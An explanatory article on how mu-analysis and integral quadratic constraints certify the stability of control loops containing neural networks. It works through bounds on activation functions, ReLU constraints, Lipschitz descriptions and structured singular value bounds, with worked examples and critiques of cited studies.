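# What mu-analysis and integral quadratic constraints certify about systems with learned components, and what their margins tell

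## Feedback loops, learned components and stability certificates

Mu-analysis and integral quadratic constraint (IQC) analysis are mathematical tests for the stability of feedback systems. Both belong to robust control, a branch of control engineering that took shape from the late 1970s on and deals with the gap between a system and its mathematical model. To apply either test, an engineer describes one part of the system exactly and the rest only by bounds. Passing the test proves that the whole system is stable for any behavior of the second part within those bounds. Mu-analysis grew out of John Doyle's work on the structured singular value, a quantity written with the Greek letter mu. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) recounts that Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer published the IQC framework in 1997, building on earlier work by Yakubovich and Zames.

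Since about 2000, engineers have applied the same tests to systems that contain a neural network. In his doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, Kretchmar (2000) wanted a controller that could keep learning by trial and error on a real machine. Most machines cannot tolerate even a moment of instability, so he needed a proof of stability. Random simulation runs can probe stability but carry no formal guarantee, as Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) point out in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Engineers use the tests to search for a certificate, a mathematical object (often a matrix) whose existence proves a stated property of the modelled system.

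### A loop with one state

The plant is the system to be controlled, and the controller computes the signal that steers it. The state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant does next. In the simplest of Kretchmar's examples, a positioning task, the state is a single number x, and in each step of a hundredth of a second the control signal u shifts it:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

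The controller compares x with a target r and corrects a tenth of the error, so u(k) = 0.1(r − x(k)). With the target at zero, plant and controller together form the loop

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k)

If the state starts at 1, it moves to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on towards zero. Zero is an equilibrium, which means that the loop stays there once it reaches it. It is also asymptotically stable, which means that a loop that starts near zero remains near it and converges to it. A more aggressive controller can make zero unstable. If it corrected 2.1 times the error, the multiplier would be −1.1 and each overshoot would be larger than the last.

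This loop is linear and time-invariant (LTI), meaning that doubling the starting state doubles every later state and the same rule applies at every step. Stability is easy to check for such loops. If there is one state, the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. A matrix replaces the multiplier when there are many states, and its eigenvalues must all have magnitude below 1.

The difficulty starts when a network joins. Kretchmar kept the ordinary controller and let the network add a correction to its signal, so that the loop began with decent performance and an engineer could switch the network off. His own network for this task had three hidden units. One is enough for illustration: let the correction be a·tanh(e), where e is the error r − x, tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at 1 and −1, and a is a weight set by training. With the target at zero the loop becomes

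x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) − a·tanh(x(k))

Doubling the start no longer doubles the trajectory, and the eigenvalue check now covers at most the immediate neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

### Lyapunov functions and the small-gain theorem

A Lyapunov function assigns every state a number that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step of the loop. Kretchmar pictures a bowl on whose surface the state can only move down. For the loop without the network, a parabola will do:

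V(x) = x²
V(x(k+1)) = 0.81 V(x(k))

V drops by 19 per cent a step, so the state must approach zero. The same V works with the network in place and a = 0.5. The ratio tanh(x)/x is always between 0 and 1, so each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9, and V falls again. The method is attractive because it doesn't require computing a trajectory.

Its weakness is that someone has to find V, and there is no general method for doing so for nonlinear systems. The search is usually restricted to quadratic functions V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is an unknown symmetric matrix. For an LTI loop x(k+1) = Ax(k), V is positive and falling when P is positive definite and AᵀPA − P is negative definite. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition on unknown matrices. A solver reports whether it is feasible, and if it is, the P it returns is the certificate. If part of the loop is known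 only by bounds, one V must fall for every behaviour the bounds allow. *On Structured Lyapunov Functions and Dissipativity in Interconnected LTI Systems* (2019) formulates robust stability this way.

The small-gain theorem works with signals instead of states. Take the size of a signal to be the square root of its energy, the sum of its squared values. The energy gain (L2 gain) of a block is then the largest factor by which the block can enlarge a signal's size. In the loop without the network, suppose that an outside disturbance d(k) is added to the right-hand side at every step. A steady push of 0.01 eventually holds x at 0.1, ten times the push, and no other disturbance does worse, so the gain from d to x is 10. The theorem concerns two blocks that feed each other: if each has a finite gain and the product of the gains is below 1, finite disturbances produce only finite signals in the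 loop. For a network with a = 0.05, whose gain is 0.05:

size of x ≤ 10 × (size of d + 0.05 × size of x)
size of x ≤ 20 × size of d

The derivation assumes that the loop starts from rest. The second line follows from the first because 10 × 0.05 is 0.5, which leaves half of x on the left-hand side. If the product were 1 or more, the rearrangement would give no bound.

Summarizing a whole network with a single gain takes little computation, however deep the network is, but it is crude. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes small-gain tests as scalable but potentially highly conservative, meaning that they can fail to prove properties the loop actually has. The paper uses a variant of the gain that compares two trajectories of the same loop, because the network's biases (constant offsets) can move the equilibrium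 or eliminate it, leaving no fixed point to measure from.

### Redrawing the loop in M–Delta form

Both mu-analysis and IQC analysis require the engineer to redraw the loop as two blocks. M holds everything LTI. Delta holds everything nonlinear or uncertain. For the one-unit network, call the signal that enters the tanh function v and the signal that leaves it w. Everything else is linear, and the loop splits into

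M: x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + a·w(k), v(k) = −x(k)
Delta: w(k) = tanh(v(k))

Substituting one line into the other gives back the original loop exactly. M now contains the plant, the ordinary controller and the network's weight, and Delta contains only the tanh function. Larger networks can be separated in the same way. Yin and colleagues stack the inputs of all the activation functions (the nonlinear functions in the hidden units, such as tanh) into one long vector and their outputs into another, and collect all weights and biases in a single matrix on the linear side. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) get a similar separation by designing the controller from the outset as a trainable linear interconnection closed through a known activation map.

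Engineers treat a network as uncertain even when they know its weights exactly, because tools for LTI systems with bounded uncertainty are mature, while exact analysis of a nonlinear network in a loop is mostly intractable. They replace the exact activation function with a bound on it, such as the fact that tanh(v)/v lies between 0 and 1. Kretchmar accordingly distinguishes two versions of the network. The "applied" version runs on the machine. The "testable" version has bounded blocks in place of the activation functions and serves only for analysis. This replacement loses information, though redrawing the loop does not. If the bounds contain the activation functions, a stability proof for the testable version also holds for the applied one.

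Delta also includes ordinary model uncertainty. Friction, wear and delays make every plant differ from its model, and the difference can have large effects. In a distillation-column example that Kretchmar took from a control textbook, a controller tuned to the model sent one output to 6.5 instead of 1 when the two input gains were off by 20 per cent in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues therefore attach two separate blocks to an LTI plant, one for the network and one for perturbations such as actuator saturation, time delay or unmodelled dynamics.

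### Where the learning sits

The simplest learned component is a trained controller with fixed weights. Yin and colleagues study this case, and Kretchmar calls the corresponding problem static stability.

A controller that keeps learning while it runs poses a harder problem, which Kretchmar calls dynamic stability. Checking each new set of weights separately is not enough, because switching between stable controllers can make the loop unstable. Suppose that a plant has two state variables, and that the loop sends the state (p, q) to (2q, 0) with one set of weights and to (0, 2p) with another. If the weights are held fixed, either loop brings every state to zero in two steps. But if the controller switches between the two sets at every step, the state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps growing. Kretchmar therefore treated the weight changes as uncertainty. He gave each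 weight a range, included the ranges in Delta with the activation functions, and allowed learning only within ranges that had passed the test.

The network may also be part of the plant model, since engineers have long trained networks to imitate a plant's response. In work from 1994 that Kretchmar reviews, Bass and Lee trained one on the difference between a plant and its linear model, bounded the network's size, and applied a variant of the small-gain theorem. Such a network goes into Delta just as a controller network does. But a controller network runs with the same weights that the analysis used, whereas a model network is only an estimate of a physical machine. A certificate for the loop with the estimate therefore applies to the machine only if another block in Delta covers the error of the fit.

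### What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

If the test passes, every block that satisfies the bounds gives a stable loop. The actual network satisfies the bounds, so the loop with that network is stable. This conclusion holds for the model, which consists of the engineer's M and the uncertainty included in Delta. It holds for the physical plant only as far as the model contains the plant.

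Conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a loop can be stable without meeting them. *Distributed Semidefinite Programming with Application to Large-scale System Analysis* (2015) states this explicitly for the IQC theorem, and Wang and colleagues set out to derive sufficient conditions. The exact value of mu can determine whether some member of a suitable set of uncertain LTI blocks destabilises the loop. But a network is one particular nonlinear block, and the loop may be stable with it even if another block within the same bounds would destabilise it.

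In the one-state loop, for example, a network with weight a = 0.5 has gain 0.5 and the rest of the loop has gain 10, so the product is 5 and the loop fails the small-gain test badly. Yet the parabola V has already proved this loop stable, and near zero it converges faster than it would without the network. If training instead produces a = −0.5, the product is again 5, but each step near zero multiplies the state by about 1.4, and the state leaves the equilibrium and drifts to around 5 or −5. A gain has no sign, so the small-gain test cannot distinguish the helpful network from the harmful one and certifies neither. When Kretchmar introduces the theorem, he wrongly concludes that two blocks with gains 2 and 5 make the energy grow tenfold on every pass around the loop. That may happen, but a product of 10 only means that the theorem offers no guarantee.

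Tighter descriptions of the network reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Quadratic constraints on the activation functions retain more information than a gain and still lead to LMIs, but, as *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) puts it, "at the expense of introducing conservatism". A stable loop can also fail because the solver searches only a chosen family of certificates, and a valid one may lie outside it. Kretchmar's claim that his static test identifies all unstable neural controllers follows from the guarantee that any loop that passes is stable. That guarantee does not establish how many stable controllers also fail.

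### Kretchmar's question

In his concluding chapter, Kretchmar called mu-analysis and IQC analysis "litmus tests" because he had used them to sort controllers into stable and not stable. He noted that mu-analysis also returns a number, which he took as an approximate idea of how stable or unstable the loop is. But a designer often has several networks that all pass. Some may even compute the same function with different weights, so their control performance is identical and only their stability properties could separate them. The designer then lacks graded information about how much better one controller is than another. Kretchmar left open whether the two tests contain information, beyond stable or not stable, that would help an engineer select a controller, and he thought this a very promising direction for research.

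## How a neural network is replaced by bounds on its activations

The one-unit network splits easily because it contains a single tanh. A practical network chains many of them. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies the activation function to every entry of the result. With two hidden layers, a state x going in and a control signal u coming out, the computation is

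v1 = W1·x + b1, w1 = tanh(v1)
v2 = W2·w1 + b2, w2 = tanh(v2)
u = W3·w2 + b3

The vectors v1 and v2 have one entry per neuron (hidden unit). If we stack v1 and v2 into a vector v, and w1 and w2 into a vector w, we can make the same M–Delta split as before, with the weights and biases in M and only the entrywise function w = tanh(v) in Delta.

This representation preserves the network's layers. The output of a first-layer neuron leaves Delta, passes through W2 inside M and re-enters Delta as part of the input to a second-layer neuron. Circular equations like these could have no solution, or several. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* shows that they have exactly one for ordinary layered networks, because each layer depends only on earlier ones and the equations can be solved in order.

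### Tanh as a varying gain

Kretchmar divides each neuron's output by its input and calls the ratio γ:

γ = tanh(v)/v, with γ = 1 at v = 0

Now tanh(v) = γ·v. This is still exact, and it looks linear except that γ depends on v. It is close to 1 for small inputs and falls towards 0 for large ones. The approximation comes in the next step, where the engineer drops the dependence on v and keeps only the range:

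γ = 0.5 + 0.5δ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1

The fixed 0.5 is a known gain and moves into M. Only δ stays in Delta, and each neuron gets its own δ.

Kretchmar's first attempt was γ = δ, which allows gains from −1 to 1, twice the necessary range. The one-state loop shows how much this matters. With network weight a = 0.5 it becomes

x(k+1) = (0.9 − 0.5γ)·x(k)

If γ lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and the loop is stable for every δ. If γ may also be negative, the multiplier can reach 1.4 and the proof fails. The wider range reflects only that tanh has gain at most 1, so it discards the sign, as the small-gain theorem does. Because the narrower range keeps the sign, it gives multipliers from 0.9 to 1.4 when a = −0.5, and the harmful network correctly gets no certificate.

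The replacement is safe because δ = 2γ − 1 reproduces every gain that tanh can have, so the test covers the real network. Kretchmar's proof instead compares the worst-case gains of the two versions of the network and shows that the testable version's is at least as large. That comparison would not be enough by itself, because a worst-case gain has no sign.

The bound discards the exact shape of tanh and all correlation between neurons, so it also covers many behaviors that tanh cannot produce. The gain may be 0.1 at an input of 1 and 0.9 at an input of 1.01, although tanh never jumps. The gain may also change from one step to the next while the input stays the same, and two neurons that receive the same input may have different gains.

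The range also includes γ = 0, which disconnects the neuron. A test that uses the range from 0 to 1 can therefore pass only if the loop is already stable without the network, as Kretchmar's theorems assume. If the plant needs the network to stay stable, an engineer must use a lower bound above zero.

### Narrower bounds on a limited region

Take a one-state plant that drifts away from zero by itself, with a network that pulls it back:

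x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) − 0.5·tanh(x(k))

Gains between 0 and 1 give multipliers from 0.6 to 1.1, which don't prove stability because a multiplier above 1 would let the state grow. If the state is between −1 and 1, the gain of tanh is lowest at the ends of that interval, where it is tanh(1)/1, or 0.76. The multiplier then lies between 0.6 and 0.72, so the state shrinks at every step and never leaves the interval. The restriction to a region is unavoidable here, because a state that starts above 5 grows without bound.

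Yin and colleagues call this kind of bound a local sector. For inputs of size at most r, the gain of tanh lies between tanh(r)/r and 1. The lower bound is 0.92 for r = 0.5, 0.76 for r = 1, 0.48 for r = 2 and 0.33 for r = 3. In Kretchmar's notation, limiting inputs to size at most 1 changes the gain from 0.5 + 0.5δ to 0.88 + 0.12δ, which leaves about a quarter of the uncertainty.

In a deeper network the engineer chooses a range for the inputs of the first layer and computes the rest, a procedure known as interval bound propagation. Since tanh is increasing, the ends of each input interval give the ends of the output interval. An input of the next layer is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a bias, and its extreme values are

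weighted sum of the interval centres + bias ± sum of |weight| × half-width

Suppose two first-layer tanh neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so their outputs lie between −0.76 and 0.76. If a second-layer tanh neuron combines these outputs with weights 1 and −0.5 and no bias, its input lies between −1.14 and 1.14, and its gain (the ratio of its output to its input) lies between 0.71 and 1. Repeating this calculation for every layer takes little more computation than evaluating the network.

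It also treats the two first-layer outputs as unrelated. If both neurons received the same input, the input to the second-layer neuron could never exceed 0.38, and that neuron's gain would stay above 0.95. An interval that is too wide in one layer also widens the intervals in the next.

Local bounds hold only for inputs inside the chosen range, so an engineer who uses them must also prove that the loop stays inside it. The resulting certificate therefore includes a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium. A wider range for the first layer could cover more starting states, but it loosens the bounds on every neuron and makes the proof harder.

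### When the equilibrium is not at zero

So far each gain compares a neuron's output with zero. That works if every neuron has zero input when the loop is at rest. Biases usually prevent this, and so does a target other than zero. What matters for stability is then how the signals deviate from their values at equilibrium. If a neuron rests at input v*, the relevant ratio is

(tanh(v) − tanh(v*)) / (v − v*)

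which is the slope of the straight line from the resting point to the current one. For a neuron that rests at 1 and whose input stays between 0 and 2, it lies between 0.20 and 0.76. Far from the steep middle of the curve the neuron responds weakly, and an offset bound records this. Yin and colleagues compute the lower end from the two endpoints of the interval in the same way, and remark that the upper end can also be tightened below 1.

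The change to deviations also removes the biases. The equilibrium satisfies the same equations as every other state, so subtracting the two sets cancels all constants and leaves M purely linear. The engineer must know the equilibrium to do this. If uncertainty in the plant can move it, v* is unknown, and the engineer can use only bounds that hold between any two points of the curve, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of two trajectories.

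### The bounds as quadratic inequalities

A statement such as "w/v lies between α and β" does not fit directly into a linear matrix inequality. Multiplied out, it does. The sector bound becomes

(w − α·v)(β·v − w) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is positive or zero exactly when w lies between the lines α·v and β·v. It is quadratic in v and w, as is the Lyapunov function, so the two can be added. In the one-state loop with a = 0.5, M gives v = −x and x(k+1) = 0.9x + 0.5w. For V = x², the change over one step is

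V(k+1) − V(k) = −0.19x² + 0.9xw + 0.25w²

If w is arbitrary, the change in V need not be negative. But tanh satisfies w(v − w) ≥ 0, which here is −xw − w² ≥ 0. Adding 0.9 times that quantity to the right-hand side gives −0.19x² − 0.65w², which is negative for every nonzero state. Since the added quantity is non-negative, the change in V must also be negative. For a = −0.5, no factor in place of 0.9 makes the sum negative for every nonzero state.

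The factor 0.9 is a multiplier, one of the unknowns that the solver looks for. In a network with many neurons, Yin and colleagues give each neuron its own non-negative factor λ and add up the sector inequalities, each written in deviations from equilibrium:

Σ λᵢ (Δwᵢ − αᵢ·Δvᵢ)(βᵢ·Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0

Every term concerns a single neuron, so the sum contains no information about how neurons relate to each other.

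A slope restriction is a stronger statement. It takes any two inputs of the function, with outputs w and w′, and bounds the slope between them:

(w − w′ − α(v − v′))(β(v − v′) − (w − w′)) ≥ 0

Tanh satisfies the slope restriction with α = 0 and β = 1, since its derivative stays between those values. A gain between 0 and 1 would not guarantee this, as the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 showed. Kretchmar's IQC version of the network uses the slope restriction and the fact that tanh is odd (reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output).

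The slope restriction relates two points on the activation curve, but a test that looks at one neuron at one moment gives only one. The only other known point is the equilibrium, and using it reduces the slope restriction to a sector bound. To gain anything beyond that bound, an engineer must compare the neuron with itself at another time, which takes a dynamic multiplier, or with another neuron at the same time.

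### Constraints that link neurons

The comparison between neurons is possible because they all apply the same function. If neurons 1 and 2 both apply tanh, their inputs and outputs are two points on one curve, and the slope restriction holds between them:

(w1 − w2)((v1 − v2) − (w1 − w2)) ≥ 0

Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and 1.2. Separate sector bounds allow the first output to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the second anywhere from 0 to 1.2, so the second minus the first can range from -1 to 1.2. The joint constraint narrows that range to between 0 and 0.2, and it forces equal inputs to give equal outputs. Without it, the analysis treats two copies of a neuron whose contributions cancel as uncertainty, which can lower a margin even though they have no effect on the control signal. Since tanh is odd, the same inequality holds with the signs of v2 and w2 reversed.

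Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, describe the family of such constraints for functions with slope between 0 and 1. It amounts to

wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0

for every matrix Q whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose rows and columns all have non-negative sums. A diagonal Q gives back the separate sector bounds. The off-diagonal entries carry the comparisons between neurons.

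A full Q makes the problem larger. With 100 neurons it has 10,000 unknowns, while a diagonal Q has 100. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks*, Grönqvist and Rantzer (2022) explain that using one set of constraints per layer keeps the problem small and sparse but discards information about correlations between layers. They prefer to link adjacent layers, because the network's weights already couple them.

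Biases cause trouble here as well. In deviations from equilibrium, a neuron resting at 0 applies tanh(d) to a deviation d, while a neuron resting at 1 applies tanh(1 + d) − tanh(1). These functions differ, so the comparison no longer holds in this form. Grönqvist and Rantzer conclude that for tanh only the slope bounds on individual neurons remain valid. Allowing for the offset that a non-zero equilibrium requires therefore loses most of the constraints that link neurons.

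### Constraints specific to ReLU

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) in place of tanh. It returns the input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU has the same sector and slope bounds as tanh, but its two straight pieces allow much sharper statements:

w ≥ 0
w ≥ v
w(v − w) = 0

The last line is the sector inequality, which becomes an equality for ReLU because the output is always either 0 or v. The solver can therefore multiply it by a factor of either sign, whereas the factor on an inequality must be non-negative. The first two lines require w and w − v to be non-negative. Products of these terms are then also non-negative, even when the terms come from different neurons, which gives many more quadratic constraints. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) derives constraints of this type and adds some based on scaling,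 since doubling any input to ReLU doubles its output. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) uses the static constraints to build a dynamic one.

How much this extra information tightens the bound depends on the network. Grönqvist and Rantzer construct a network for which it makes a large difference. Two ReLU neurons receive y and −y, and the network outputs the first neuron's value minus the second's. For positive y the output is y − 0, and for negative y it is 0 − (−y), so the network returns its input and has gain 1. With the full set of ReLU constraints, they compute a bound of 1 on the gain. With only the slope restriction between two runs of the network, the bound is 2, because that restriction alone allows both neurons to pass their inputs through at once. Each additional block of this kind stacked on the first doubles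 the weaker bound, so ten blocks have a bound of 1,024 and a true gain of 1.

In Grönqvist and Rantzer's second example, a network filters the measured output of a plant before it reaches a conventional controller, and the network is trained to reproduce its input. They ran a stability test after every training step, using only static constraints between adjacent layers, and the test passed at every step after the 884th. They take this as a sign that the full set of constraints is not always necessary. This run does not establish whether the earlier networks were unstable or were stable but impossible to certify.

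Vahedi Noori and colleagues found all the quadratic constraints that hold for n ReLU neurons, for any n. Each neuron is either on or off, which gives 2ⁿ patterns, and the network layer is linear within each pattern. A quadratic constraint is valid if and only if it satisfies one condition for each pattern. The researchers also proved that only ReLU and its mirror image satisfy all of these constraints. The mirror image returns negative inputs unchanged and turns positive ones into 0. Quadratic constraints cannot exclude it, because a quadratic expression has the same value when all its variables change sign.

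Quadratic constraints can therefore preserve the shape of ReLU and the correlation between neurons almost perfectly, but they are hard to compute. Ten neurons have 1,024 activation patterns and fifty have more than 10¹⁵, and even a single condition is awkward to check, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues solve a relaxed version of the problem. In their two examples, which they describe as academic, this gives tighter bounds than the usual constraints.

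### Bounding the whole network at once

All these descriptions require the weights, and they grow with the number of neurons. An engineer can instead ignore what happens inside the network and bound only its overall behaviour. The simplest such bound is a Lipschitz constant L: if two inputs differ by some distance, the outputs differ by at most L times as much. This also has a quadratic form,

L²·|x − y|² − |f(x) − f(y)|² ≥ 0

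and it holds for every network with that constant. A network may keep learning under the same certificate as long as its constant stays below the limit. On the other hand, one number discards the sign of the response, the roles of the individual inputs and outputs, and everything known about the neurons. Finding a good constant is a problem in itself. Multiplying the gains of the layers gives 2 for Grönqvist and Rantzer's network, whose true constant is 1.

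Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, propose a middle way. They bound each partial derivative of the controller separately, that is, how strongly each output reacts to each input. Their example is a function with two inputs and two outputs:

f(x1, x2) = (tanh(0.5·x1) − c·x1, sin(x2)), with c unknown but at most 0.1 in size

The function's Lipschitz constant is 1, but its partial derivatives give more detail. The first output depends only on x1, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second only on x2, with a slope between −1 and 1. To use these bounds, Jin and Lavaei write the change in each output as a sum of terms, one per input, and apply a sector inequality to each term. The total number of terms is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, regardless of how many neurons the network has.

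In the one-state loop, a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 allows multipliers from 0.4 to 1.4, while knowing that the network's derivative lies between 0 and 0.5 restores the range from 0.4 to 0.9. The remaining conservatism comes from letting the pieces vary independently. A controller that computes tanh(x1 + x2) always reacts equally to both inputs, but the bounds permit a full reaction to one and none to the other. For an LTI plant, Jin and Lavaei prove that their test passes whenever the loop is stable for all independent pieces within the bounds. The conservatism that remains in that case therefore comes from describing the network by these bounds, and a better solver would not remove it.

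Jin and Lavaei tried the method on two simulated plants with controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). In the first, four aircraft fly in formation, and each measures only its distance from its neighbours. The second is a standard model of the New England power grid, in which generators share information with selected others to restore the frequency after a disturbance. Both plants are nonlinear, so Jin and Lavaei also bounded the sine terms locally, assuming angle differences of at most 60 degrees for the grid. They then looked for the largest constant they could certify under three descriptions of the controllers.

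| Description of the controllers | Flight formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| One Lipschitz constant | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Derivatives set to zero where a controller does not see a signal | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Derivatives also limited to mostly one sign | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The step from 0.4 to 0.6 is an increase of half, although Jin and Lavaei call it a doubling. The first two rows differ only in that the second uses the known wiring of the controllers, which adds no restriction and stays true throughout training. The third row allows a derivative of up to 2.5 in one direction but, with the allowance of a tenth that Jin and Lavaei suggest, only 0.25 in the other. A controller with a derivative of −1 may therefore satisfy the second row and violate the third, so the third row does not cover every controller that the second covers, even though its number is larger. Jin and Lavaei also took the signs of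 the derivatives from what they observed during training, and a certificate from the third row no longer holds if a sign changes. They enforced the Lipschitz limit by shrinking the weights whenever the network exceeded it, but this does not fix the sign of a derivative.

In a typical run, the trained controllers lowered the value of the cost function from 58.3 with the original controller to 41.0 for formation flying, and from 50.8 to 23.9 for frequency regulation. These results do not show how much the finer description helped, because Jin and Lavaei did not compare these controllers with others trained under the smaller limits. Controllers they trained for the grid without any limit earned slightly higher rewards at first, but after about 500 iterations their performance declined while their Lipschitz constants kept growing, and they eventually destabilised the grid.

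## The structured singular value test and the uncertainties it covers

Once every activation is written as a fixed gain plus an uncertain δ between −1 and 1, an engineer can use mu-analysis to look for the smallest combination of δs that destabilises the loop. If that combination requires a δ outside this range, the loop is stable, provided the δs behave over time as the test assumes. Most of the difficulty in applying the test to neural networks comes from this assumption.

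### Definition

The definition starts from two constant matrices joined in a loop:

z = M·p
p = Δ·z

Delta must have a prescribed block structure, which for a network is diagonal with one δ per neuron. The size of Δ is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For a diagonal matrix this is simply the largest |δ|. Usually the two equations have only the solution z = p = 0. But if I − MΔ is singular, nonzero signals can sustain themselves in the loop without any input, and Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, call such a loop unstable. The structured singular value is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest Δ that has this effect:

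μ(M) = 1 / min {size of Δ : det(I − MΔ) = 0}

If no Δ of the given structure makes I − MΔ singular, μ is 0. A μ of 0.5 means the smallest destabilising Δ has size 2. Since the engineer has scaled every δ to lie between −1 and 1, μ below 1 means no allowed Δ is large enough to destabilise the system.

A small matrix from Treil's *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound* shows how the structure of Δ affects μ. Its rows are (1, R) and (0, 1), with R large, say 100. If Δ is diagonal, the determinant is (1 − δ1)(1 − δ2), which is zero only if one δ equals 1, so μ is 1. If Δ may be any matrix, a single off-diagonal entry of 0.01 can make the loop unstable, and μ is about 100. That entry would let one neuron's input directly drive another neuron's output, which cannot happen inside Δ.

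### The frequency sweep

In a control loop M has memory, so describing it takes a matrix for each frequency rather than one constant matrix of gains. Because M is LTI, it responds to a sinusoid with a sinusoid of the same frequency, changed only in size and phase. A complex number records both changes, so a matrix of complex numbers, M(ω), describes M completely at each frequency ω. The standard version of μ allows complex δs because an LTI block in Delta also has a complex value at each frequency.

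Suppose M is stable and Δ grows from zero. The loop reaches the edge of instability when an oscillation at some frequency can just sustain itself, which happens when det(I − M(ω)Δ(ω)) = 0. The engineer therefore computes μ of M(ω) across all frequencies and takes the peak. Seiler (2009) notes that this gives a necessary and sufficient condition for stability with structured LTI blocks. In practice, the sweep uses a finite grid, so it can miss a narrow peak between two grid points.

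### A loop with one neuron

The positioning loop from Kretchmar's first task, with a network of a single neuron, is small enough to do by hand:

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) − v·tanh(w·x(k))

Here v and w are the neuron's two weights, and their product g = vw is positive. Writing tanh(w·x) as (0.5 + 0.5δ)·w·x gives

x(k+1) = (0.9 − 0.5g)·x(k) − 0.5g·p(k), with p(k) = δ·x(k)

M is the path from p to x. A sinusoid moved one step ahead in time is the same sinusoid multiplied by e^(jω), so

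M(ω) = −0.5g / (e^(jω) − (0.9 − 0.5g))

With a single δ, the condition 1 − Mδ = 0 gives δ = 1/M, and μ is just |M|. As ω runs from 0 to π, e^(jω) travels along the unit circle from 1 to −1. It comes closest to the real number 0.9 − 0.5g at one of these two ends, at a distance of 1 − |0.9 − 0.5g|. Therefore

peak μ = 0.5g / (1 − |0.9 − 0.5g|)

For g = 1 the peak is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, so the smallest destabilising δ has size 1.2. At δ = −1.2 the multiplier 0.4 − 0.5δ equals 1. Up to g = 1.8 the peak lies at frequency zero and equals g/(g + 0.2). It then moves to the highest frequency and reaches 1 at g = 1.9. The true stability limit of this loop is also g = 1.9, because tanh has slope 1 at zero and the multiplier near zero is then 0.9 − 1.9 = −1. Replacing tanh with a bounded gain therefore does not make the limit on g conservative in this one-neuron loop.

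Kretchmar ran the sweep on his own trained network with three hidden units and found a peak of about 0.128. He concluded that the loop was very stable and that the low value left room to adjust the weights during learning.

### Lower and upper bounds

With many blocks, μ is no longer a simple absolute value, and computing it exactly becomes very hard. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues, 1994) proves that the problem is NP-hard when some or all of the uncertain quantities are real, and *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* (1998) extends the result to purely complex blocks. No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Software therefore computes lower and upper bounds on μ.

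The simplest bounds come from changing the structure. If all δs had to be equal, the smallest destabilising one would have size 1/ρ(M), where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue. If Δ could be any matrix, the smallest would have size 1/σ(M), where σ is the largest singular value. The diagonal structure lies between these extremes, so

ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ(M)

For Treil's matrix with R = 100, the bounds are 1 and about 100, which is not much help. D-scaling, a change of units across the blocks, tightens the upper one. Suppose that the engineer measures each neuron's signals in a new unit, the same for its input and its output. The δs do not change, because the unit cancels, but M becomes DMD⁻¹, with the units on the diagonal of D. Hence

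μ(M) ≤ σ(DMD⁻¹) for every such D

In the example, a ratio of 10,000 between the two units shrinks the entry 100 to 0.01 and the upper bound to about 1.005. The best units are also easy to find. Packard and Doyle show that the bound is below a number β exactly when some positive diagonal matrix X makes M*XM − β²X negative definite, where M* is the conjugate transpose of M. This condition is an LMI, so a solver can lower β until no such X exists.

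A change of units cannot improve the lower bound, because it does not change the eigenvalues of M. Packard and Doyle instead multiply M by matrices Q that have the structure of Δ and preserve the length of every vector. The largest spectral radius of QM over all such Q is exactly μ, but the search for it can have several local maxima. Only the search for the upper bound is an LMI, although Kretchmar describes both searches that way. The usual method for the lower bound is an iteration related to the power method for eigenvalues. According to Packard and Doyle, it works well in practice but sometimes fails to converge, and it can settle on a value below μ, or even below ρ(M).

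An upper bound below 1 proves stability for the blocks that the test covers. A lower bound above 1 comes with a specific Δ of size less than 1 that destabilises the loop. If 1 lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive. Researchers are still extending the algorithms to other structures. Mushtaq (2022), for example, gives bounds for a full matrix block that appears several times in Δ, which arises in models of fluid flow.

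The upper bound is exact for small problems, and Treil credits Doyle with the proof for up to three separate blocks. When some uncertain quantities are real, engineers add a second scaling matrix, G, to exploit this. *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of (D,G)-Scaling* (Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu, 1997) gives the general rule. Each real scalar block and each repeated complex scalar block counts as 2, each full complex block counts as 1, and the upper bound is guaranteed to equal μ if and only if the total is at most 3. A neuron with a complex δ counts as a full block of size one, so the guarantee covers up to three neurons, or only one if the engineer declares the δs real.

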